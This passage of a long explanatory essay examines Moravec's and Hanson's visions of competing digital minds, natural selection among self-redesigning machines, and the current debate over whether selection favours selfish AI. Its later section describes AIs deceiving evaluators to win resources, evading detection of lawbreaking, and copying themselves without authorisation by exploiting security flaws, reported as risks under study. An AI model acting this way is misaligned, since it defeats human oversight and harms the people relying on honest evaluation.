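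When Hanson circulated the idea in 1998, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders of a settled region and leave the interior relatively untouched. In a mailing-list reply that March, Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long. Moravec also expected the interior to be competitive. He told Blair that robots near Earth would have no room to expand because other robots would surround them, so they would have to compete by thinking and would gradually turn themselves into computers.

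## How would digital minds compete with one another?

The crowding that Moravec expected near Earth would eventually affect almost every robot. He argued in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that as the robots' territory grew, a smaller share of it would be undeveloped frontier. Geometry supports this. Suppose robots spread from the Sun at one light-year per decade. Once they have gone 10 light-years in every direction, 27% of their territory is less than a decade old. At 1,000 light-years, only 0.3% is. Robots behind the frontier could get more matter only by taking it from a neighbour.

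They could still make better use of what they had. In *The Senses Have no Future*, a reworking of the earlier essay, Moravec (1997) wrote that they would have to "grow in place", much as city landowners build upwards. They would turn themselves into computers, including their limbs and sense organs, then shrink the components to fit more in and write more efficient programs. Moravec called the result "cyberspace", a region converted into computers, where minds live as software and move from machine to machine. He expected cyberspace to become so powerful that it would spread outwards faster than the robots still working on the frontier.

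Faster thinking would also make this region feel larger. A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, which would feel like 15 days to a mind that thinks a million times as fast as we do. Such minds would deal mostly with their near neighbours, and Moravec gave distance as one reason they would not all merge into one.

### How many minds would fit?

Moravec worked out how many people a solar system could hold if its atoms became computer memory:

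- A human mind takes up less than 10¹⁵ bits, which is close to his other estimate of one byte per synapse.
- A simulated body and surroundings take a thousand times as much, so each person needs 10¹⁸ bits.
- A city of a million people needs 10²⁴ bits.
- The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms. At 100 atoms per bit, they could store 10⁵⁴ bits, or 10³⁰ cities.
- With 10¹¹ stars in a galaxy and 10¹¹ galaxies, the visible universe has room for 10⁵² cities.

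The online version of the essay gives the last figure as 10⁵¹, but 10³⁰ × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ is 10⁵². The mistake hardly matters, because a single solar system would hold 100 million times as many cities as there are stars in the visible universe.

Almost all of the solar system's atoms are in the Sun, so engineers would have to take the Sun apart to use them. The planets alone have about 10⁵⁴ atoms, still enough for 10²⁸ cities.

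The estimate covers only storage, and energy is a bigger problem. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, which would give each of the 10³⁶ inhabitants of Moravec's cities less than a billionth of a watt. A human brain uses about 20 watts. At room temperature, an ordinary computer must release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat for every bit it erases, so each mind could erase about 10¹¹ bits a second. Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ instructions a second when he wrote the essay. Even if each instruction erased only one bit, everyone would think about a hundred times more slowly than we do. Colder computers could do better, as could "reversible" ones, which avoid erasing bits, but power would probably still run short long before memory.

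By 1997 Moravec was using a much higher limit on storage. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein had calculated the most information that a sphere of matter can contain, which is proportional to its mass times its radius. For the matter in one human body, the limit is about 10⁴⁵ bits, enough to store 10²¹ cities. At 100 atoms per bit, the same body would hold only about 70 cities. Nobody knows how to get close to Bekenstein's limit, and only black holes are thought to reach it.

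The limit also means that minds cannot keep growing in place forever. Moravec put it at 10⁸⁶ bits for the solar system, which is 10³² times his earlier estimate of 10⁵⁴. Going from the earlier figure to the limit takes about 106 doublings, so minds that doubled their storage every year would get there in little more than a century. After that, a mind could get more memory only by moving to the distant frontier or taking it from a neighbour.

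### Working for memory and computing time

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, minds live in "something of a free market". They sell their work to pay for memory and computing cycles, which they need as we need food and shelter. Some do the equivalent of manual labour, converting undeveloped matter into computers or improving old ones. Others do research that helps the builders, or write programs that customers can add to their own minds. Agents find opportunities and negotiate deals for a commission, while banks store and lend computing space and time. Artists also make a living, because some customers happen to like their work.

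A mind that cannot cover its costs shrinks and disappears, or merges with another. Moravec thought the closest parallel today was the way companies grow, break up and combine. A struggling company can close an office and carry on, and an artificial mind built in separate parts might do much the same. A human mind cannot sell a third of its memory so easily. It could save on computing time by thinking more slowly, but would still have to pay for storage.

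Hanson raised a similar problem in an early post on Usenet, an online discussion network. He suspected that a mind tuned to run at one speed might do badly at a lower one. If its income fell, it might move to cheaper hardware, earn even less there, move again, and so on. He therefore thought the most successful agents might be those that could grow or shrink gradually. If one copy of a person was about to go bankrupt, it might merge with another copy and so avoid the experience of dying.

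Moravec never explained who would enforce contracts or protect property in this market. In 1997 he described the competition between neighbours as "boundary pressure, infiltration and persuasion". A robot that understood matter better than its neighbour might take some of the neighbour's space by force or threats, or by promising that a merger would benefit both. One that understood minds better might give its neighbour useful information, subtly slanted to make the neighbour serve the sender's purposes. Stronger minds would almost always win, so a weak mind could lose everything even if it did good work and paid all its bills.

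Programmers already have to worry about such gifts. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer noticed that logging in to a computer took half a second too long. He traced the delay to a back door in xz, a free compression tool that many computers on the internet use. A volunteer calling himself Jia Tan had contributed useful work to the tool for about two years before adding the back door. The engineer found it by luck, and Jia Tan was presumably no smarter than the people he fooled.

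### Software parasites

The software parasites that Moravec expected among the Exes had simple forerunners. In the 1980s, A. K. Dewdney used his Scientific American column, *Computer Recreations*, to describe Core War, a game in which programs move about in a computer's memory and attack one another. Readers wrote back with so many stories of real viruses and worms that he published a "bestiary" of them. People had written these programs, whereas Moravec predicted that parasites would evolve.

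In *Evolution and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the ecologist Thomas Ray showed that this can happen in a small artificial world. He treated processor time as energy and memory as raw material, so his programs competed for the same two things as Moravec's minds. He started with a single 80-instruction program that could copy itself. The computer occasionally introduced random errors and removed old programs when the memory filled up.

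Parasites about half the length of the original program soon appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead. Their shorter code took less time to copy, so they spread quickly as long as there were enough neighbours to exploit. Then resistant programs appeared, followed by programs that used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves.

Some of Ray's programs that could copy themselves unaided also became more efficient, shrinking to 22 instructions. They lost nothing of value, since all they did was copy themselves. A human mind could lose a great deal under similar competition, because much of what it contains does not help it earn memory or processor time.

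Moravec's minds would be intelligent enough to look for parasites, which Ray's programs could not do. But the parasites could be intelligent too, and a market in mental software would give them an easy way into those minds.

### Why uploads would have to change

Moravec thought a human mind would do badly in this economy, mainly because it would need a simulated body. He cited reports that people in sensory-deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about 12 hours, and concluded that an upload would need a constant illusion of having a body to stay sane. He estimated that the body and its surroundings would take up about 999 of every 1,000 bits the upload paid for, and that the matter needed to hold 10³⁶ uploads in simulated cities could hold 10³⁹ minds without simulated bodies or surroundings. His example of a bodiless mind was a chess program, which uses a compact mathematical description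 of the game and does not represent wooden pieces or an opponent's stare.

An upload would also waste computing time by translating everything twice. Its software might present an account balance as a pile of gold coins, and its visual system would then have to turn the coins back into a number. Moravec compared the upload to someone in a deep-sea diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

The thousandfold penalty is probably much too high. Moravec did not derive it, and his city of a million people needs exactly a million times as much storage as one person, as though everyone had a private copy of the city. Suppose instead that each inhabitant has a mind of 10¹⁵ bits and a simulated body of the same size, and that they all share a city of 10²¹ bits. Counting an equal share of the city, each person would need only 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, three times as much as a bodiless mind, even though the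 city could be a thousand times as detailed as the private surroundings in Moravec's estimate.

Even a small disadvantage can be decisive if competition lasts long enough. If two groups of minds start with equal wealth, and one grows its wealth by 10% a year and the other by 9%, the first will be almost a hundred times as rich after 500 years. That is a very short time for minds that expect to live for millions of years. Moravec thought a few uploads might survive by selling art with a human flavour. In 1992 he called this a niche, but by 1997 he expected such niches to be only "momentary".

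Most uploads would therefore start using less computing power. They could replace the full simulation of a body, and the parts of the mind that interpret sight and sound, with simpler programs that produced much the same experience. An upload would still see colours and faces, but the computer would represent only the details the upload noticed. Video games already do something similar by not drawing what is behind the player.

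That would not be enough to catch up with artificial minds designed for the work. An upload might then buy programs from them to replace its own ways of thinking, one at a time, until no trace of its original body remained in its thoughts. Moravec admitted that the result would no longer be human in any sense, and in the 1997 version he wrote that "it will have become an AI".

Each purchase might seem sensible, as each step did in his earlier story of the robot surgeon. But the surgeon replaces a piece of brain only after checking that the computer's version sends the same signals, so the patient should end up with the same mind. An upload in cyberspace buys a new part because it works differently from the old one. Someone could believe that the surgeon's patient survives and still think the upload has gradually replaced itself with someone else.

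Moravec's earlier descriptions of such changes made them sound much more attractive. In *After Life*, he imagined an upload that speeds up its thinking a thousandfold. It finds ordinary life too slow, so it adjusts its program to delay boredom. It also needs more memory, because every month now feels like more than 80 years. It then borrows other people's memories and skills until most of what it remembers happened to someone else. Moravec had written in *Mind Children* that a mind that wants to be immortal must "adapt constantly from the inside". People in these texts change mainly to get more out of a very long life, whereas in *Pigs in Cyberspace* they change because competition forces them to.

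Moravec accepted this and thought humans might live on inside the new minds, in simulated replays of our history. Bostrom later objected that the same streamlining could remove everything that makes a mind's existence worthwhile.

If minds trade their parts freely, it also becomes unclear who is competing. In *Networking in the Mind Age*, a response to the draft of Moravec's second book, Alexander Chislenko argued that even AI visionaries still pictured minds as separate bodies. He pointed out that if one robot slips on a banana peel, all the others can learn over a network to avoid the next one, which is far more efficient than each learning by falling. He expected most robots to become front ends for shared intelligence. A person angry at a robot's mistake might then find that it came from a temporary fault spread across many computers, with no single machine to blame.

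Chislenko did not expect the network to become one giant mind, because property, privacy and security would keep parts of it separate. Moravec's position was closer to Chislenko's than Chislenko suggested, since Moravec wrote that boundaries between minds would be fluid and "ultimately arbitrary". But in Moravec's market, someone has to own the memory and pay the bills.

### Hanson's cheap copies

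*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), which Moravec and others commented on in draft, describes an economy in which the competitors remain recognisable people. Hanson assumed that artificial intelligence would prove extremely hard to design, and that engineers would learn to copy a brain before they understood it, just as a programmer can move software to a new kind of computer without knowing how the software works.

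The uploads' main competitors would be copies of themselves. Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy will earn enough to find life worth living. The copy arrives fully trained and can borrow the price of its own hardware. As long as lawyers earn more than her minimum, she has reason to allow another copy, and each one pushes wages down. Even if only a few uploads thought this way, pay would fall to nearly the lowest amount that any of them would accept, and a large share of contract lawyers might be copies of one person.

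Hanson expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for an emulated mind, or upload. He told Gizmodo that the wage for each job would fall to the sum of three costs, which we can write as

*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *p*

where *h* is the cost of renting the hardware, *T* is the cost of training one em for the job, *n* is the number of copies that share this cost, and *p* is whatever extra it takes to get two capable ems to compete. Suppose hardware costs $5,000 a year, training costs $1 million and each copy works for one year. Ignoring *p*, ten copies would have to earn $105,000 each, but a million copies would need only $5,001. Cheaper hardware would lower the wage further, to far less than a human being needs to survive. Minimum-wage laws could prevent this, as Hanson accepted, but employers could look for places that did not have them.

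Low wages would also change who the uploads were. Most people today would refuse to copy themselves into a life of hard work and poverty, but a few would not mind, and their copies would soon outnumber everyone else's. Hanson expected the typical upload to value life even when it was hard or short, and it might see the death of a recent copy as little worse than forgetting a party it had attended while drunk. He did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because those who copied themselves recklessly would multiply at first but then lose out to those who invested in skills, useful rest and copies that paid for themselves.

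In a 2000 mailing-list reply to Hanson, Hal Finney, another of his commenters, was still worried about the uploads' quality of life. In the essay, Hanson answers that people who choose many poor copies over one rich one get what they want, much as parents accept a lower standard of living to have children. This answer is less reassuring when competition has already selected for people who make that choice.

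Ordinary humans would lose their wages but could live on their investments. Hanson's economic model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* found that machines may at first raise human wages by making the remaining human jobs more productive. Once machines can do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. But total wealth would keep growing, so anyone who owned shares in the new economy could stop working and still get richer. An economist writing on Econlib restated Hanson's view that machines would vastly outnumber people and earn only subsistence, while people consumed far more.

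This comfortable outcome depends on uploads respecting human property, but in Moravec's cyberspace, weaker minds could not rely on stronger ones to respect theirs. Hanson argued that groups living side by side seldom try to rob each other. In his example, short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they don't because they have tall friends and know that blond people might be next. He thought violence was more common between groups that lived apart, so he warned against banishing uploads to space. Moravec wanted to send former humans there to keep Earth safe, but by Hanson's reasoning, this might make violence between them and Earth more likely.

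They also disagreed about the value of a human mind. Moravec thought our senses would become a burden once all work consisted of exchanging information. Hanson expected much useful work to involve physical objects for a long time, and the human brain is unusually good at handling them. He therefore thought many uploads would keep bodies, though not necessarily large ones. He calculated that an upload 7 millimetres tall could think and move about 260 times as fast as we do, but it would use 16 watts and glow in air.

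Hanson's uploads stay human mainly because engineers do not yet understand minds well enough to redesign them. Competition can still select among existing personalities, and drugs or hard experience can change them in new ways. In 1999 a correspondent replied to Hanson that uploading technology would probably also make possible many kinds of partly conscious software, some of which might do thousands of jobs at once. An employer who needed only a lawyer's skill with contracts would then have little reason to pay to run the rest of her mind, such as her childhood memories. Hanson agreed that the age of uploads would end once engineers could build good artificial minds or substantially redesign human ones, and said it was particularly hard to see beyond that point.

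So far, technology has followed the order Moravec expected, with AI ahead of uploading. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion. Nobody is close to uploading a person, but AI systems already draft contracts. Hanson's argument about copies applies to AI systems as well. If people ever become uploads, they will probably have to compete with artificial minds from the start, as Moravec expected.

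## Would this be evolution by natural selection?

Moravec thought natural selection would determine which digital minds survive, as it does with animals, even though these minds would trade parts of themselves. This is odd, because in *After Life* he had looked forward to culture escaping its Darwinian roots. In *The Age of Robots*, he also wrote that Exes would propagate "less by reproduction than reconstruction", improving themselves rather than having offspring. He therefore had to explain how selection could act on minds that seldom reproduce and can redesign whatever they dislike about themselves.

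### Why planning would not be enough

Moravec answered that even superintelligent planners would make fatal mistakes. To choose a good redesign, an Ex would have to predict how the new version would fare. It could predict an asteroid's orbit well enough, but its neighbours would be harder to predict, because they would be about as clever as it was and would be redesigning themselves and trying to predict its moves at the same time. The new version might also be more complex than the mind that designed it. Testing a prototype would reveal only the problems that appear quickly.

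Human engineers have the same trouble with prototypes. In 1930 the American chemist Thomas Midgley inhaled one of his new refrigerant gases and blew out a candle with it, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. It took until 1974 for two other chemists to work out that such gases could destroy the ozone layer.

But that mistake destroyed no country. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and manufacturers switched to other gases. Mistakes lead to selection only if they destroy those who make them, or put them at a permanent disadvantage, before anyone can correct the problem. This is more likely among Exes, which may be consumed by their neighbours, than among refrigerator manufacturers. Even so, an Ex could learn from watching a neighbour fail, which would reduce the effect of selection.

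Moravec also wrote that the survivors would be "the lucky few who happen to make mostly correct choices". If they were merely lucky, their successors would be no better at choosing, just as a pale moth darkened by soot still has pale young. For selection to have a lasting effect, the survivors must pass on a trait that made them more likely to succeed.

### What would an Ex inherit?

Moravec's candidate was the constitution, the core of principles that an Ex would hardly ever change. He compared it to a person's fundamental beliefs, which change much less than their general knowledge.

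An Ex would usually find it safer to keep the principles that had worked so far, because it could not work out the effects of changing them. Moravec's examples are traits such as aggressiveness, generosity, contentment and wanderlust, whose effects might take ages to appear and could not be fully simulated. Occasionally an Ex might alter a principle slightly, by accident or after long study, or borrow one from another Ex. As the better versions spread, constitutions would be "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world".

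This fills the gap left by luck and also solves much of the problem about reproduction. An Ex passes its constitution to its next version when it rebuilds itself, and gives a second copy to any colony it founds. We can measure how much matter and computing power the Exes with each constitution control, instead of counting offspring.

Borrowing makes the process less like biology. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that man-made organisms would evolve in the way that the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck had wrongly proposed for animals. Lamarck believed that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. An intelligent artificial giraffe could decide that a longer neck would be useful and redesign its young to have one. Farmer and Belin expected people to edit the machines' designs at first and the machines to do so later. Selection could still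 operate, since it can favor a useful trait whether the trait began as an accident or a plan, but if planners made only good changes, there would be no bad ones for selection to remove.

### Companies, Exes and digital minds

Companies differ and often fail, so they meet two of the three conditions for natural selection, but they do much worse on the third, inheritance. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, pointed out that much of a company's character comes from its leaders, and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission". A spin-off may resemble its parent company a little, but the resemblance is gone after a few generations.

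DNA, by contrast, picks up only about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. It has to be this reliable because selection is slow. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene that gives a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population. By his estimate, companies have had at most ten generations, so people must have designed nearly everything complicated about them.

McDonald's shows how companies pass on improvements. In 1962 a franchise owner in Cincinnati, who was losing Catholic customers on Fridays, invented a fish sandwich. Head office tried it and put it on the menu across the country, so the sandwich spread without any other restaurant having to close.

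Yudkowsky's objection is much weaker against Moravec's robot companies, because their managers would be software. A robot company could give every subsidiary an exact copy of its chief executive. But Moravec wanted lawmakers to build the same core laws into all these companies. If those laws held, companies would vary mainly in their products and methods, and selection could not change their basic attitude to people.

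Exes would vary enormously, inherit constitutions and sometimes eat one another. But they might live for millions of years, and a region full of immortals would not meet Yudkowsky's conditions for significant evolution. Those conditions include variation, accurate inheritance and the frequent birth of a large part of the population, over many generations.

However, Yudkowsky was asking what it takes for selection to build complex adaptations, such as an eye, from scratch. His argument shows that selection would be poor at this in a world of exes, but exes would have engineers for that work. Moravec needed selection only to determine which finished designs survived, and one round can be enough for that. A reader made this point in reply to Yudkowsky, with the example of tiny robots that copy themselves until a built-in switch stops them. If one robot passes on a broken switch, its descendants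 could overrun everything after a single mutation.

Digital minds fit the theory best. They can copy themselves exactly within seconds, edit the copies, and disappear if they cannot pay for memory. Ray's small programs did evolve in roughly this way. Random errors are a less promising source of variety in ordinary software. Farmer and Belin noted that such errors almost always ruined the computer viruses of the time, so programmers had to write the new versions. Language models offer a less destructive kind of variation, because a person or another model can reword their instructions without breaking them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) applies this idea in an experiment that evolves prompts for models including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

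### How fast would a better constitution spread?

Suppose that one constitution controls 1% of all the matter the Exes hold and grows by 2% a year, while the rest grows by 1%. After *t* years, the ratio of the faster group to the slower one is

(1/99) × (1.02/1.01)^*t*

The faster group catches up when this equals 1, which happens at *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.02/1.01), or about 466 years. It would be easy to overlook for a long time, with less than 3% of the total after a century and less than 7% after two. But 466 years after catching up, it would have 99%.

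An advantage of a tenth of a percentage point would take about 4,600 years to produce the same result, and an Ex might well live that long.

In the first 466 years the losing group still grows about a hundredfold, and both groups together need about 200 times as much matter as at the start. If matter runs out before then, the faster-growing group can keep gaining only by taking it from others.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) proves a general version of this result. If one of two separate lines has a larger long-run growth factor per generation, the other line's share tends to zero. The growth factors include all later descendants, so a constitution that makes its first owners rich could still lose if it also leads them to design reckless successors.

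How reliably the constitution passes from one version to the next matters as much as its advantage. Biologists describe both effects with an equation named after the American geneticist George Price:

change in average trait = Cov(relative fitness, trait) + average change in transmission

The covariance measures how strongly the trait is associated with success. In the example, it adds about 0.01 percentage points to the faster group's share in the first year, and about 0.25 points a year when the groups are equal in size. The other term measures how the trait changes as it passes to the next generation.

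If 1% of the faster group gave up the useful principle every year, the losses would cancel the group's advantage, because 1.02 × 0.99 is slightly less than 1.01. The principle will therefore spread only if the average Ex keeps it for more than a century. Moravec's theory depends on Exes that redesign almost everything about themselves but leave their constitutions alone for very long periods.

### What could stop the process?

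Machines could copy their constitutions far more accurately than animals copy DNA. A computer can attach a 256-bit check code to a file, and the chance that a randomly damaged copy still matches it is about one in 10⁷⁷. Yudkowsky discussed a related proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the building instructions for self-copying devices so that changing a single bit scrambles the whole plan. A damaged device then could not pass on a slightly different plan.

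Exact copying stops evolution if all the devices start with the same instructions, because nothing varies and the covariance in Price's equation is zero. But if Exes already have different constitutions, exact copying would help the best one spread, because Exes that had it would never lose it by accident. In Harris's model, fitness need not rise if AIs design their successors freely. But it rises to the highest level they can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of making a "locked" copy, which keeps producing copies like itself.

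Minds might also preserve their goals deliberately. Carl Shulman, writing about uploads, imagined a group of copies of one person with thoroughly tested loyalties. Because experience might slowly change a copy's values, each would agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh copy. Such a group would keep its goals but lose some of what its members had learned, so a rival group that kept its experienced members might outgrow it. Preserving goals can keep a group the same for a very long time, but it cannot prevent a group with different goals from displacing it.

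To prevent that, something has to control all the competitors. Bostrom calls this a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a world government, a dictator, an AI or even a moral code that everyone reliably enforced. Because he feared what competition would do to minds, Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control the process in the long run. In the example above, a singleton could keep everyone's share constant by taking about 1% of the faster group's matter each year. It would have a long time to notice the problem, but it would have to reach every Ex, including any that had left for another star.

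Moravec's arrangements for Earth would make a singleton less likely. He wanted his anti-trust clauses to ensure "diversity and multiplicity" among robot companies, so that no single one could take over. But natural selection also requires diversity and multiplicity. His arrangements could not easily protect against both a dominant machine and evolution, unless the companies' shared laws themselves amounted to a singleton.

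A singleton would also have to prevent selection inside itself. The human body is a fairly good singleton for its cells, which nearly all carry the same genes and stop dividing when they should, but cancer still causes about one in six deaths worldwide.

Whether a singleton will form depends partly on how suddenly AI improves. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall thought it unlikely that one machine would quickly get far ahead of all the others. He expected early AI to need expensive hardware and have software full of mistakes, and he thought a new machine would take years to gain experience. He expected about a decade to pass between the first truly general, self-improving AIs and ones significantly more capable than people, with no one group in control. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers instead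 of programmers, which looks wrong now that AI systems write a lot of software. But several companies still have systems of similar ability, as he expected.

### Would reputation make the machines decent?

Moravec did not think that selection would make Exes cruel. "In the land of immortals," he wrote, "reputation is a ponderous force," because an Ex that cheated would find it hard to regain the trust of neighbours with such long lives and memories.

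Hall made the same argument in more detail. He relied on tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, in which computer programs met repeatedly and chose each time whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperated, each got 3 points, and if both cheated, each got 1. If only one cheated, it got 5 and the other got nothing. The winner was "tit for tat", which cooperates at first and then does whatever the other program did last. Hall expected honest AIs to find one another and prosper in the same way. They could track one another in more detail than people can, and might even let others inspect their programs to prove that they would keep a promise.

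Suppose that players score by Axelrod's points, that there is a 99% chance of another round after each one, and that nobody ever again cooperates with a known cheat. An honest player can expect 300 points in all. A player who cheats in the first round can expect only 104, because its bad reputation limits it to about 99 points after the first 5.

But the cheat does better if cheating once brings in more than 201 points, the amount earned in 67 rounds of honest trade. Absorbing a neighbour entirely might well be worth that much. A cheat can also use a good reputation to commit such a fraud, as the financier Bernard Madoff did to attract investors for decades.

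Long life may not make an Ex patient either. If it can double its resources every year, a point today is worth two points next year. Suppose there is one round a year and the rewards of trade stay the same size. Honesty is then worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, while cheating is worth 5 now and then 0.5 + 0.25 and so on. Both add up to 6, so honesty has no advantage. Reputation would therefore deter cheating least on a fast-growing frontier, where Moravec's argument most depends on it.

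Hall himself named another condition. AIs may differ in power much more than people do, especially if some get an early lead in acquiring resources, and this could remove the pressure to return favours. He hoped that trade would still protect the weak, since both sides can gain even when one is better at making everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four "doohickeys" an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. If you give Joe 12 widgets for eight doohickeys, you save half an hour and he saves four hours, compared with each making what you need yourselves.

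But half an hour of your time is worth only four widgets. If you could take Joe's workshop and put a second worker as good as you in it, you would gain 64 widgets a day. Economists are right that the strong gain from trading with the weak, but they usually assume that the strong cannot take the workshop.

Hall also replied to this, noting from 2006 World Bank figures that about 80% of the wealth of rich countries consists of skills and institutions, which a thief cannot easily carry off. Human skills are hard to steal because they are in people's heads, but an Ex that absorbs another could keep its useful thoughts, so Exes might not have this protection.

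An Ex also has to remain recognisable for its reputation to matter. One that rebuilds itself, merges with others and sells parts of its mind might lose its bad reputation along with a discarded part. Even an honest program that others can inspect is no guarantee of future behaviour if its owner can rewrite it. Hall therefore looked for traits that a mind would choose to keep through every redesign. He suggested an understanding of economics and the ability to give trustworthy guarantees, because a sensible mind would never think itself better off without them. He also listed self-interest, since others can reward or punish a self-interested mind. These traits would help an Ex deal fairly with its equals but don't require it to be kind to anyone else, so Moravec's hope that former humans would stay decent depends largely on the constitutions they take with them.

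### Who selects the AI systems of today?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, extended the argument from beings in space to the AI systems that companies are building now. He argued that competition would lead companies and armed forces to use many different AIs and to supervise them less and less. In his view, the AIs that spread most would tend to be selfish, and they would end up controlling the future.

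"Selfish" is a technical term here, which The AI Safety Book, a textbook on these risks, defines as furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others. An AI can do this without any selfish feelings. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, gives the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that are harder to understand. People happily use the new systems and lose some control over them.

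In Hendrycks's clearest example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI may hardly ever break the law, but it has more options, so it will sometimes make more money. Other companies will then copy it. If this is right, having some developers build considerate AIs will not help much, because others will build less considerate ones that outcompete them.

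The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), replied that this is closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild. They borrowed the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. It becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners direct more of the process. Wild animals have to look after themselves, but farmers and pet owners can choose which animals to keep and favor docile ones. In a talk, *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry gave the example of dogs, which people have bred to be friendly and obedient. In the same way, customers can select AIs that are helpful and unaggressive, even in a ruthless market.

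Boudry and Friederich are right that selection does not automatically produce selfishness. But people have also bred dogs to guard and to fight. An AI that hides its owner's crimes may be perfectly obedient to the owner, who selects it. Breeding protects the public only if the breeders want what the public wants, or if the law makes them act as if they did.

Breeders can also produce traits they did not want. Poultry farmers who kept choosing the hens that laid the most eggs sometimes chose aggressive birds, which laid well at the expense of their cage-mates. A human breeder could still correct this by changing the basis for selection. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir selected whole cages that laid well instead of individual hens, and deaths from pecking fell sharply.

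Harris's model gives a reason why this could be harder with AI. People decide which AIs receive computing power, but the AIs design their own successors. Suppose an honest AI scores 90, while another deserves 85 but deceives its evaluators into giving it 95. They will give more resources to the deceiver. Harris shows that if deception adds to success in this way, evolution will favour both ability and deception. He suggests selecting AIs by their performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of by human judgement. This would remove one opportunity for deceit, but many qualities people want from an AI, such as tact or concern for bystanders, are hard to test this way. His model also leaves out communication between AIs, which might let them cheat together.

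The biologist Eörs Szathmáry joined the dispute in 2026 with a PNAS paper written with Viktor Müller and Luc Steels. According to Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Boudry agrees with the three that ecosystem scenarios are very dangerous, but he thinks they overstate how close we are to one.

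Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that breeding itself can fail, because evaluators have to judge a complex AI mainly by its behaviour and may miss rare disasters. A simple calculation supports them. If an AI passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below three in 10,000. If a million copies then do a thousand similar tasks each, that rate still allows up to 300,000 failures, one of which might be an AI copying itself somewhere its owners cannot reach.

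Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They accept that this ability did not come from evolution. To start an ecosystem, the copies would also have to survive without their owners' help, pass on differences and compete for computers. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle and to the agreement between their intuition and Hendrycks's. This is a reasonable argument for taking precautions, but we can't infer from it how likely such an escape is.

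It is also unclear whether selection has had time to do much. Hendrycks wrote that millions or billions of AI generations might pass within a human lifetime, but a leading company may now release only a few major models a year. At two generations a year, Yudkowsky's gene with a 3% advantage would need 384 years to spread. Developers can change a model much more in an afternoon, so their decisions matter far more today than selection does. This would change if AIs began to produce and release their own successors without waiting for people.

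Moravec's future includes both situations that Boudry and Müller's group discuss. On Earth, customers and voters choose among robot companies, as breeders choose among animals. An Ex has no breeder, and Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies. Dogs went through a similar change in Australia. People brought them there more than 3,000 years ago, and some went wild and became dingoes. Dingoes still look like dogs but hunt for themselves, and for more than a century Australians have maintained a fence thousands of kilometres long to keep them away from sheep.

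## Why did he welcome being superseded?

Moravec expected the future to belong to machines that had gone wild. In his synopsis of *Robot*, he wrote that we ought to give intelligent machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

Moravec conflated three claims: that machines will supersede us, that we can survive this in some form, and that it will be good. Someone might accept one and reject the others, for example by thinking the change unavoidable but dreading it, or by thinking that a civilisation of machines would be splendid but that no human being would live to see it. When Platt said that the machines would bring about "our demise", Moravec replied that they would be "a continuation of us". He was defending the outcome as good by claiming that we would survive it. Most of his reasons depend on that claim, so they are only as strong as his account of survival.

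### Machines as children

Moravec told Platt that robots would no more make us extinct than a new generation of children makes adults extinct. In the synopsis he called the machines "ourselves in more potent form". In *No Loyalty to DNA*, his New Yorker review of *Mind Children*, Leithauser (1989) took this as a request to redraw the tree of life so that its main division would no longer be between plants and animals.

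Parents do not have to share genes with their children. Moravec had two stepchildren. An adopted child can pick up a language, a trade and a sense of humour from its parents, and perhaps a robot could too.

The comparison with children is much weaker as an account of what happens to the parents. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children. Moravec expected robots in a free market to displace us by outbidding us for food and land, which children do not usually do to their parents. A closer comparison would be a grown son who takes over the family business and the house and leaves his parents with nowhere to live, which his talent would not make acceptable.

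Paul Fernhout spent nine months in Moravec's laboratory in 1986, while Moravec was writing *Mind Children*. A researcher there told him forcefully that robots would make humans obsolete in about fifty years. The researcher thought this was good and was working as hard as he could to bring it about. The conversation troubled Fernhout for years. Around 1992, as a graduate student in ecology and evolution, he wrote a reply, which he later posted online as *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?* (2008).

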